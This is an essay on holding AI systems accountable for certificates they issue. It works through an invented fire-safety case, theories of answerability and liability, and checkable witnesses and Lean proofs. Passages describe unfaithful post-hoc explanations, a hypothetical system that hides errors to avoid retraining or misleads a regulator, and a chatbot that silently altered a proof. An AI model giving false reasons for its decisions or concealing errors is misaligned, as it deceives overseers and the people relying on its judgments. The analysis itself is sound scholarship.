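# Accountability for certificates issued by AI systems: questioning, genuine reasons and liability

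## What a certificate is and what accountability asks of its issuer

A certificate states that something meets a particular standard, and its issuer puts it out so that others can rely on it. Auditors certify company accounts, inspectors certify lifts and boilers, and an arbitrator's award similarly declares whether a party met its obligations. Traditionally a person made the judgment behind such a document, and anyone with standing could call on that person to explain it. Institutions have now begun to hand part of the judgment to AI systems. For example, the American Arbitration Association has an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards, and the allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, concern audit reports. It is unclear whether anyone can hold such a system to account for what it certifies, or what questioning would have to show for its answers to count as the real reasons for a decision.

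In an invented example, a certification body issues 10,000 fire-safety certificates a year for apartment buildings and uses an AI system to assess the buildings. For each one, the system reads the inspector's report, photographs of the stairwells and doors, and the maintenance records for alarms and extinguishers, compares them with the fire standard, and approves or refuses. Fourteen months after it approves one building, a fire spreads up a stairwell there whose doors did not close, and investigators establish that the building did not meet the standard at the time of approval.

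The residents can ask the inspector what she saw on the day, the director why the body bought the system, and the developer how the system was trained. But it was the system that judged this building, not any of these people. Anybody with access can type a question into the system and get a fluent answer within seconds, though the value of that answer is much less clear.

The case also separates two roles that one person usually fills. The certifier is the person, body or system whose judgment the certificate expresses, here the AI system. The signatory is the named person or body that adopts the certificate and answers for it, here the certification body. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate, whether or not they paid for it. In this case the owner paid, but the tenants, the insurer and the mortgage lender rely on it too.

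### Why people rely on what they cannot check

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that a thing demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. This is the 2020 wording, as reproduced in Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation*. An earlier wording, in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that the decision follows a review. Certification is attestation by a third party, according to *What is certification?* (2021), a page by the now defunct International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Issuing a certificate therefore involves a decision by definition, and it makes sense to ask for the reasons behind it. A note to the definition of attestation adds that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so any duty to pay when a certificate turns out to be false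 has to come from somewhere else.

A tenant cannot verify fire safety by looking, and living in the flat for years will not help her much, since a broken alarm looks the same as a working one until there is a fire. Economists call fire safety a credence attribute. Buyers can see the colour of a shoe in the shop and learn how well software performs by using it, but they cannot verify a credence attribute before or after the purchase.

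Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked whether it is irrational to believe something without having the evidence for it, or whether there are good reasons for belief other than evidence of its truth. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, recounts Hardwig's observation that he himself held many beliefs for which he had no evidence. Hardwig could imagine collecting it for some of them, but the size of the world and the limits of his time and intellect prevented him. Most people are in the same position about the safety of most buildings. It can be reasonable for them to rely on a certificate, but only because of some fact about the certifier, such as its competence, its record, or what happens to it when it is wrong.

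The last of these matters because the certificate is also a credence good. The tenant can't inspect the certifier's work any more than she can inspect the wiring, and a certifier has much the same temptation to hide defects as the seller whose goods it vouches for. The Grenfell Tower fire in west London, which killed 72 people in June 2017 according to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire*, showed how heavily people can rely on certificates. The British Board of Agrément, a trusted certifying body for construction products, had published certificates for the cladding and for an insulation product on the tower. Heath, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, reports that contractors and building control officers told the public inquiry they had trusted the products because of those certificates. The inquiry then spent a week questioning the Board's current and former employees.

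### Accountability before a forum

Much of the writing on accountability for AI uses a definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* by Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an official or agency was subject to accountability. On his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and defend what it did, if the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and if it may then face consequences. For a certificate, the actor is the certifier, and the forum is the court, regulator, client or public entitled to question it.

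Suppose the forum is the fire regulator. The actor must first inform it by handing over the inspection report, the photographs, the maintenance records and whatever reasons the system gave at the time. Posting the whole file on a website would not be enough. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise the information.

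In the discussion that comes next, the regulator points to a photograph of a stairwell door wedged open, asks why the system passed the doors, and presses further if the reply is thin. A language model seems well equipped for this because it can answer follow-up questions at any hour without losing patience. Discussion is also where an answer can look satisfactory but be worthless.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should also include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because without the possibility of a sanction, an actor merely provides information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman may secure redress without any formal power to punish, and because a forum can also reward. Bad publicity counts, and so do consequences imposed by someone other than the forum. After the fire, the regulator might suspend the certification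 body, and its clients might leave. The body can retrain the system or switch it off, though it is doubtful that this is a consequence *for the system* in any sense that matters.

A forum may also struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways around it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single actor, hold the person at the top to account, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge individuals by what each contributed. He finds the last approach the most morally adequate. Automation also damages that approach the most, since in the fire case the contribution that mattered was the judgment about the doors, and no individual made it.

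Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three elements to AI and concludes that in too many cases "we cannot question it, enter into a discussion with it, let alone sanction it". One of his examples is the Houston school district, which scored its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that linked them to their pupils' test results. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a score, yet the district used the scores in decisions on dismissal and pay, in effect acting as signatory to results it could not explain. It took about a decade before the teachers won in court and the practice ended.

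Kun's complaint needs restating for language models, because anyone can question one but lacks a reason to believe its reply. Under his own remedy, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI rather than the AI itself, and sanctions lead to changes in later versions of the system. He illustrates this with an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm. The auditors obtained the company's cooperation, tested whether it had correctly implemented a known rule against discriminatory selection, and agreed to give it 30 days to address any negative findings before publication. By Kun's account, they skipped the debating stage and still reached a judgment. That worked for a rule that auditors could test directly, but it leaves open what a forum should do when the dispute is about why a system judged a particular case as it did.

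### Answerability and liability

Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of giving one's reasons and responding to challenges to them. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word for the initial duty to explain, while Bovens connects it with the questioning that follows. Answerability includes both. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for loss or bear a penalty. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to confuse them, especially after a disaster.

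A British public inquiry offers answerability without liability. Under section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry panel cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it can make findings of fact even if others may infer liability from them. According to the official commentary on the Act, inquiries aim to restore public confidence and prevent a recurrence, not to punish. A witness may face days of hostile questions about her reasons, but the panel cannot order her to pay anyone. After the Grenfell fire, more than 900 people settled civil claims in a High Court case. The BBC notes that this settlement was separate from the inquiry. The settlement was not a finding of liability.

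The reverse case is strict liability, where the law imposes a penalty regardless of fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, discusses the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water. A person commits it even if he did not know what he was doing and nobody could reasonably have expected him to know. The court does not need his reasons to convict him, and an honest account of them is no defence. Duff thinks such convictions unjust. He also uses "answerability" in a wider sense, to mean being the author of something one must answer for, and holds that liability always requires it. The polluter may well be answerable in that sense, but he is liable whether or not he gives any reasons.

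Most cases lie between these extremes, and much then depends on the quality of the explanation. Duff's everyday example is a driver who has damaged a parked car. The car's owner should not blame him if he swerved to avoid a small boy, but she may if he swerved to avoid a snail. Some statutes work the same way. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food can escape conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. The certification body might similarly argue that a contractor had forged the door-maintenance log so skilfully that any careful reader would have passed the building. This is a good defence if the system relied on the log. If the system would have approved the building with no log at all, the defence gives a false reason for the approval, and the body may not know that it is false.

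### What a language model's explanation is

The system in the fire case is a language model. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it on an enormous quantity of writing and then on examples of the answers they want. Many models also accept images, after converting them into numbers as they do with text. An approval is therefore a short piece of text that the model produced as a continuation of its instructions, an inspector's report and some photographs. Nobody can simply read the reasons for the approval from the calculations that produced it.

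Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In the fire case, it might cover the alarm log, then the doors, then the extinguishers. The chain of thought at least comes before the verdict, and it can influence the verdict because each new fragment depends on the text before it. But the model may also reach its approval through calculations that never appear in the text.

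An explanation requested after a decision is weaker evidence of how the system reached it. When the regulator asks, fourteen months later, why the system approved the building, the body's staff load the old file and enter the question, and the model generates new text that reads like a reason. The model does not look up the original calculation. In a new session that calculation is gone, and the body may have switched to a newer model in the meantime. In the original session, the model can still work from the earlier text, but it still produces the explanation by predicting more text. A second request may produce different wording or even a different reason, because the choice of each fragment of text usually involves some chance. An explanation produced after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation, may be correct, but it will sound plausible whether or not it is.

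Suppose the certificate's stated reason, the one the system gives for its decision, is that the fire alarm passed its test on 3 March. The staff run the same system on the same file with the alarm test deleted, and it still approves the building. They then restore the test and replace the inspection firm's letterhead with that of an unknown firm, and the system refuses approval. Changing one fact and running the case again is called a counterfactual rerun. Here it shows that the letterhead is an operative reason, a factor that in fact moved the decision, so that changing it can change the outcome. It does not always do so, because if two factors were each enough for approval, removing only one would alter nothing.

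An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that led to the decision. The alarm did pass on 3 March, but the explanation on this certificate is unfaithful because that result was not why the system issued it. Suppose that 400 of the year's 10,000 certificates rest on reports from the same inspection firm. If the body believes the stated reason, it will recheck the alarm logs and probably find them in order. If it learns that the decision rested on the letterhead, it can send inspectors to the 400 buildings, some of which may have doors that do not close.

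Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that a forum does not need faithful explanations. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", for audit purposes only, and its written rationales as its account. Forums judge human actors by the explanations they offer, they argue, and not by unobservable inner processes, so even a post-hoc rationale has value because it reveals which norms a model has picked up. Their experiments on three fairly small models lend this some support. Training on norm-breaking examples shifted the models' rationales from compliance with safety towards self-interest, a pattern an auditor could trace back to the training data.

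For a fire certificate this seems too generous. A human witness's explanation carries weight partly because the forum can test it against documents and other witnesses, and a forum that catches a false explanation does not treat it merely as evidence of the witness's norms. Nguyen and colleagues also found that system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, could both suppress and elicit the patterns they were tracing. An operator could therefore change the model's account of a judgment without correcting the judgment. Such rationales may well help an auditor who wants to know how training has shaped a model in general, but the regulator wants to know why a particular building passed.

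A body that wants to automate its certificates has several decisions to make, and the order matters. It should first decide which parts of accountability the machine can bear, because a person or an organisation must bear the rest. Next it should ask whether its certificates need questioning at all, since nobody has to question the system if a second inspector can cheaply recheck the doors. Where questioning is necessary, or the law demands reasons, the body must keep the record from the start, because nobody can rerun a case without its file. Examiners can then use the record to test the stated reasons. Last, the body should name a signatory, who ought to know how much those tests can establish before signing 10,000 certificates a year, and settle who pays when a certificate is false.

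## Which parts of accountability a machine can bear

Consequences are the hardest of the three elements in Bovens's definition to apply to a machine. Some philosophers go further and think an AI system does not even make the statement printed on its certificate. Others treat it as a partial speaker, or think a future system could be a responsible agent much as a company is. The certification body in the fire case needs a view on this before it automates.

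### Informing the forum

Machines do best at the first stage. Fourteen months after an approval, a human inspector may remember little about one building among hundreds, and she may have reasons to embellish what she does remember. If the body has kept the file, its system can reproduce the report, the photographs and the reasons it gave at the time. This makes the system a good source of evidence, like a flight recorder. But the *obligation* to inform falls on the body, because the system does not decide which records exist or who may see them. If the regulator asks for the file and gets nothing, the body has refused, and the regulator should pursue it.

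In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that often keep the people behind computer systems from having to answer for them. The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The second is that people accept bugs as a fact of programming and therefore as nobody's fault. The third is that people blame the computer, especially when it has taken over a task that a person used to do. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

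All four barriers could arise after the fire. The developer has a large team, everyone knows that language models make mistakes, the director tells the residents that the AI approved the building, and the developer's licence excludes liability for errors. Nissenbaum's point about blaming the computer is the strongest of the four against machine accountability. "The computer did it" is usually an excuse, and a body that named its system as the accountable party would make that excuse its policy. This is a good reason not to let the system replace the people who should answer, but it assumes that there are such people.

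### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias denied that assumption for some machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he described a growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in full in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building (reproduced in Löhr, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*). It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The lift had changed its own parameters in use, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. Matthias reasons that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. If nobody could control or foresee what the lift did, and the lift cannot itself be responsible,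 then nobody is responsible for the outcome.

The argument fits the fire case only in part. Many deployed language models keep the same internal numbers until the developer updates them, so the system need not drift from what its makers built, as the lift does. Although nobody could have predicted that it would pass this particular stairwell, it was predictable that it would pass some bad ones. If the body issued 10,000 certificates a year and trials had shown that one in a hundred was wrong (both figures are invented), it could expect about 100 wrong certificates a year without knowing which ones. It would have chosen to issue certificates despite that. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. So there may be a responsibility gap for the individual judgment, but it is much harder to find one for the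 decision to automate.

Oimann and Tollon sort the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers argue that somebody meets the ordinary conditions for responsibility, some that these cases are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and some that the conditions need to change. They see an older dispute underlying this one, about whether people are responsible because of facts about them, such as their control and knowledge, or whether our practices of holding one another responsible come first, a view that goes back to P. F. Strawson.

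Residents may well be furious with the system, but their anger alone does not show that it is morally responsible, though Strawson's view might seem to imply this. Oimann and Tollon mention research showing that people do attribute moral responsibility to nonhuman agents, but young children would not become morally responsible just because most people began to hold them responsible. Defenders of Strawson's view usually add that the response has to be fitting, and it is not obvious that resentment of a language model is fitting.

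Kiener gives a very different reply in *AI and Responsibility*. He thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. He illustrates this with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so he is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that when someone fails to achieve the purpose of an obligation, it becomes an obligation to do the next best thing. For the driver, that includes explaining himself to the family and acknowledging his part. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and offers it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

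In the fire case the inspector, the developer and the director could all be answerable in this sense. Perhaps the inspector left the doors out of her report and the system misread the photograph, and neither failure alone would have produced the certificate. Kiener would still count everyone who contributed as answerable, though the size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty is and whom the residents should approach first. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to people who deploy AI agents. Someone who deploys an agent can decide beforehand what rules it must follow and when it must hand a case to a human, and she is answerable because she had that chance to take precautions. The certification body, for instance, could have told its system to refer every building with a propped-open door to an inspector.

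I think Kiener is right that plenty of people owe the residents an answer. But he also separates answerability from the ability to give a detailed explanation, and for certificates that leaves out a lot. The lorry driver can honestly tell the family that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Tenants in other buildings approved by the same system need a more detailed explanation than that, because the system may have made the same error about their buildings.

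### Whose statement a certificate is

The next stage, discussion, requires somebody who has claimed something and can be questioned about it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that language models do not make assertions. In their view, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms, and that a speaker who breaks them has something to lose.

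Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three conditions for a sanction on this account: other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model trained for accuracy may have outputs with a descriptive function, that people can track its credibility, and that it may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape it during training. But the model fails the last condition because it has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it.

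They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer responds to lost credibility, but it would be odd to say that anyone has punished it or that it was ever asserting anything. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that chatbots of the time did either.

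If Williams and Bayne are right, the system has not asserted that the building meets the fire standard, however confidently the certificate is worded. The certification body has asserted it, using the system as its proxy. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar case, taken from Green and Michel, in which a police department's AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses the fines in general without looking at each one, and a body that puts its name on 10,000 certificates does much the same. If the body tried to avoid making the assertion by declaring that the certificates were the system's own, the tenants would be relying on a claim of safety that nobody had asserted.

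Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that it is unclear whose proxy a general-purpose chatbot would be in an ordinary conversation. Certificates that carry a body's name don't have this problem. The second, which they credit to Butlin and Viebahn, is that some proxies only read out a script, while others have some freedom to interpret what the principal thinks. A proxy with that freedom makes its own assertions about the principal's beliefs, so it must meet the same requirements as any other speaker. A system that weighs a maintenance log against a photograph does more than read a script, but it supposedly doesn't meet those requirements.

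This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of chatbot speech. It matters less for certificates, because an organization can commit itself in advance to the result of a process whether or not the process counts as speech. A lottery company does this when it promises to pay whoever holds the numbers a machine draws.

Löhr objects that proxies cannot close the responsibility gap that chatbots create. He accepts the proxy account for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But he imagines a more advanced Alexa, which Amazon sells with a warning that it will take about a year to learn its owner's needs. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning. Löhr thinks Amazon is right to refuse responsibility but the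 owner still has a complaint. Promises and assertions create duties to the person addressed, and here only the chatbot seems to have made one. He concludes that either we extend our notion of responsibility to such chatbots or we have no language for what they do, and he prefers the extension.

Certificates are more like the chocolate case. The certification body charges a fee for a judgment about a building, so it can hardly excuse a mistake to the tenants by saying that its system needed a year to learn about doors. Even in the oven case, it is questionable whether a company that sells a device for controlling ovens should get to decide that the customer is responsible for the device's mistakes. Löhr's stronger point is that Amazon can check whether the program is working properly but has no access to the reasons for a particular failure. The certification body may be in the same position.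 As principal, it is bound by what the certificate says, even if it doesn't know why the system approved the building.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots do something between asserting and not asserting. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went there. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do something comparable, with a different mixture of abilities. Chatbots defend their claims, explain them and retract them when challenged. In two Llama models, researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and by shifting that activity they could make the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. But the ability to reason about other people's mental states looks brittle at best in the models Williams and Bayne discuss.

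*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, so they cannot have a theory of mind, and without one they cannot perform speech acts at all. Williams and Bayne would not require these abilities for proto-assertion, since children under three arguably lack them too.

A tenant needs somebody to be fully committed to the claim that her building is safe. Proto-assertion is not much use to her, though it may be a good description of how a language model behaves under questioning. In the same way, a visitor who cares whether the stove is off will ask a parent, even if a toddler has already said that it is.

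### Answering without blame

The best case for letting a machine answer draws on Angela Smith's *Responsibility as Answerability* (2015), which is about people. Smith holds that someone is responsible for an action or attitude when it makes sense to ask her to justify it, because it reflects her judgment about what matters. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question. In other work, Smith gives the example of a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget, but the friend can reasonably ask what forgetting shows about how much she cares.

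On this view, the residents might reasonably put their question to the system. If it gave more weight to a tidy maintenance log than to a photograph of a wedged door, that looks like a judgment about what counts as evidence of safety, and they can ask for its justification without supposing that the system can suffer or deserves blame. Kiener, by contrast, denies that a harm must reflect the answerable person's judgment, so he can hold the lorry driver answerable. The question therefore goes to whatever judged the doors if answerability requires judgment, but to the people around the system if it is enough to have caused a harm that one had a duty to prevent.

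When we ask for a justification, we normally assume that the other party can learn from criticism. Under questioning, the system may agree that the door was wedged open and that it should have refused the certificate. But it may pass an identical door the next morning, because a conversation does not change the model's weights. Even a very good discussion changes future certificates only if the people who run the system retrain it or put the correction where it will read it in later cases.

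The University of Edinburgh project *Making Systems Answer*, led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos, considers people and systems together and treats answerability as a dialogue that organisations can support with suitably designed AI. In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper from the project, Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) argue that an answer should involve more than an explanation, including restitution where harm has been established.

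Their example is the real case of Kathryn, a patient with endometriosis whose hospital stopped her opioid medication after an automated system gave her a high risk score for addiction. The score wrongly included prescriptions for her sick dogs. Several organisations had supplied the data or the software, and she had no way to make any of them answer for it.

The Edinburgh team built a chatbot to mediate in such cases and describes how a conversation with Kathryn might go. The chatbot first explains the decision and lets her challenge the facts behind it. When she says the prescriptions are wrong, it connects her to a human representative, and the hospital checks the records and restarts the treatment. She then asks for a remedy and accepts the hospital's offer. The machine provides information and manages the conversation, while people at the hospital choose whether to change the decision.

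This seems a sensible division of labour for the fire case too. But the team had only worked through an example and had yet to run simulations and workshops. The example is also favourable, because the chatbot answered from information the hospital had given it about a score it had not calculated itself, with identifiable inputs that somebody could look up and correct. The fire system has no such list of inputs and weights behind its approval, so a mediator could pass on the system's stated reasons without knowing whether they had actually led to the approval.

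### What a sanction on a model can do

A forum that finds against the system could demand that the body retrain, suspend or withdraw it, or could take money that someone had posted as security against its errors. Whether these count as consequences depends on whether the forum wants to correct the system, deter future carelessness or satisfy the people who were hurt.

Retraining is mainly a form of correction. Engineers can show the model more photographs of wedged doors and test whether it now refuses to certify those buildings. If this works, the improvement applies to every later case, whereas disciplining one inspector does little to improve her colleagues' judgment. The model doesn't need to have interests for any of this. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer is corrected in the same way, so they would not call retraining a sanction.

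Deterrence differs because a threat has to change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Baum and colleagues point out that economists' theory of delegation assumes an agent with interests of its own, which the principal can bring into line through incentives. They do not think this assumption carries over to AI agents, where the worry is that the agent has acquired dispositions that depart from its instructions. The body could tell its system that an error will lead to suspension, but this only adds a sentence to the model's input. The sentence may affect the output, but there is little reason to rely on it to produce more careful inspections. And if a system did plan ahead to avoid retraining, it could hide its errors rather than make fewer.

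Suspension can still deter the certification body, which loses fees while the system is off. Withdrawal has a similar effect, but the forum must specify what it is withdrawing. An inspector who loses her licence cannot carry on at another office, but several certification bodies might use the same model under different product names, and switching it off at one would leave it approving buildings at the others.

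Posted funds influence the behavior of whoever put up the money. If the developer forfeits a deposit over a false certificate, the developer has a reason to test the system more thoroughly, and the residents may receive some compensation. Calling the deposit the system's own money would add nothing unless the system wanted something that money could buy.

It is less clear what would satisfy the residents. They may want compensation and an assurance that the fault will not recur, both of which an organisation can provide. They may also want somebody to acknowledge what happened to them. For Kiener, an answer matters partly because it treats the injured as people with a claim on the person who harmed them. A model can generate a moving apology, but nobody has accepted the residents' claim unless a person or organisation adopts that apology. Some residents may still be pleased to see the system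 scrapped, but a regulator should be wary of offering this in place of answers from the people who ran it.

### Legal personhood and legal duties

Christian List argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) that responsibility need not be confined to human beings, since we hold companies responsible even though they, like machines, cannot feel remorse. A company can form judgments and pursue goals through its procedures, and it can be a responsible agent if it can reason about what it ought to do and control what it does. An AI system might in principle meet the same conditions. List suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or there is an arrangement for transferring liability to someone else.

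The parallel with companies is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a human being could be accountable, but it is weaker on sanctions. A fine on a company costs its owners money, and its managers may lose their jobs, so people inside the company want to avoid the next one. An AI system has no such people inside it. For a fire certificate, List's transfer of liability looks much easier to arrange and verify than moral agency.

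In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. In a 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament considered legal personality unnecessary. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, says in a blog post that AI agents cannot themselves be held accountable as long as they lack legal personhood.

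Personhood would remove that obstacle by letting the residents sue the system, but they could collect only the money somebody had given it. If it had none, personhood might mainly protect the certification body and the developer. Giving it enough money to pay the residents would in effect create a compensation fund, which the law can require without treating the system as a person.

Legal duties without personhood look more useful. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should design the agents to obey. A rule might forbid a certification system from approving any building without a dated photograph of every stairwell door. The regulator could then test the system's conduct against the rule, as auditors tested pymetrics against a rule on discrimination. Whoever deployed the system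 would still have to bear the consequences of a breach.

### What would change if AI systems had interests

Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion depends on the claim that AI systems lack interests. If a future system cared about its reputation, losing credibility could be bad for it, and it might make assertions in its own right. It might then be possible to deter or even punish it. The forum would also have to treat it fairly, and the certification body could wrong it by making it a scapegoat. This would not affect the theory-of-mind argument that language models cannot perform speech acts, because that argument rests on other grounds.

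The certification body can keep records, correct the system and set money aside for the injured whether or not the system has interests. The body remains committed to the certificates it issues in its own name, and on Kiener's view the people who helped to cause the harm still owe the residents an answer. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for a theory of machine consciousness before naming who must answer. Having interests would not make the system's explanations more reliable either. People have interests and still give false accounts of their decisions, sometimes to protect those interests. A system with something to lose could also have a motive to mislead the regulator about why it passed the doors.

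## When a certificate can be checked without questioning its issuer

If the regulator can check a result herself, she does not need an honest account of the decision behind it. Before considering questioning, a certification body can therefore choose whether to issue certificates that others can check or ask them to rely on its word. Most certificates exist because checking is too much work for the relying party, but an issuer can sometimes attach evidence that makes checking easy, and then it matters very little who or what produced the answer.

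### Answers that come with a witness

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying the two numbers by hand, without knowing how the program works. Computer scientists call a program that returns such evidence with every answer a certifying algorithm. They call the evidence a witness, and it must be easy to check even if it is hard to find.

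Suppose a building manager must close five stairwells, A to E, for repairs, each on either Monday or Tuesday. The pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E must not close on the same day, because the residents of one stairwell use the other as their alternative exit. Mathematicians would treat the stairwells as points, the pairs as lines between them and the days as colours, and ask for a two-colouring, in which no line joins two points of the same colour. The program answers that a plan exists and gives the plan as its witness: A, C and E on Monday, B and D on Tuesday. The checker confirms that each of the four pairs has one closure on each day.

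If a fifth pair, E–A, is added, the program answers that no plan exists, and the manager might reasonably suspect that it failed to find one. This time the witness is the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. The days have to alternate around the loop, so if A closes on Monday, B closes on Tuesday, C on Monday, D on Tuesday and E on Monday. But E and A can't both close on Monday. Any loop with an odd number of stairwells fails in the same way, and by a theorem of graph theory, such a loop exists whenever a two-colouring does not. A correct program can therefore always supply a witness, whichever answer it gives.

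The checker only has to compare pairs with a list and count, so the regulator can write her own in a few lines of code. A plan that passes the check keeps every listed pair apart, even if the program that found it is full of bugs or was written by a dishonest contractor. There is therefore little point in asking why the program put C on Monday. But the checker cannot detect that the list is incomplete. If the manager forgot that A and C also serve as each other's exits, the Monday closures will pass the check and trap people.

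### What a proof checker settles

Proofs that a computer can check extend the same idea to much harder claims. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. An unreleased model had largely produced them, and many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify each step. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program that applies fixed rules of logic, does this checking, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not the model.

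Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and that OpenAI conceded some of the others might contain errors. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worried about the proofs that nobody had yet formalised.

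For those proofs, a reader needs an expert with time to spare. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and just one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This seems right for certificates too, because an issuer that mixes checked and unchecked claims in one batch leaves its readers to sort them.

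A model can write both an argument and its certificate without harm when the certificate is a formal proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. An auditor who marked his own work, by contrast, would have no credibility. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that this was done for an earlier release in August. The remaining danger is a mistake in translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, since the kernel doesn't check that step.

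Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe an example that can be checked by hand. They gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative when x is at least −1 because x + 1 is not negative there and a square never is. When asked to translate the false proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the corrected proof, but the original written proof is still wrong.

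The same mismatch appeared in a result that mathematicians cared about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version. The paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

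They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can be fairly content with that, but one who wants to build on the paper's estimate cannot, because nothing has verified it. In the terms used for the fire certificate, the paper gives the stated reasons and the Lean code contains the argument that passed, so checking the result did not check the stated reasons.

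Somebody also has to read the formal statement of the theorem and decide whether it means what the author intended. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no algorithm can perform in every case. The result concerns arbitrary text, so it does not prevent a competent person from comparing one short statement with its translation, but a certification body should not expect software to take over that comparison completely. With Lean, the person can read the statement and its definitions instead of several hundred pages of proof.

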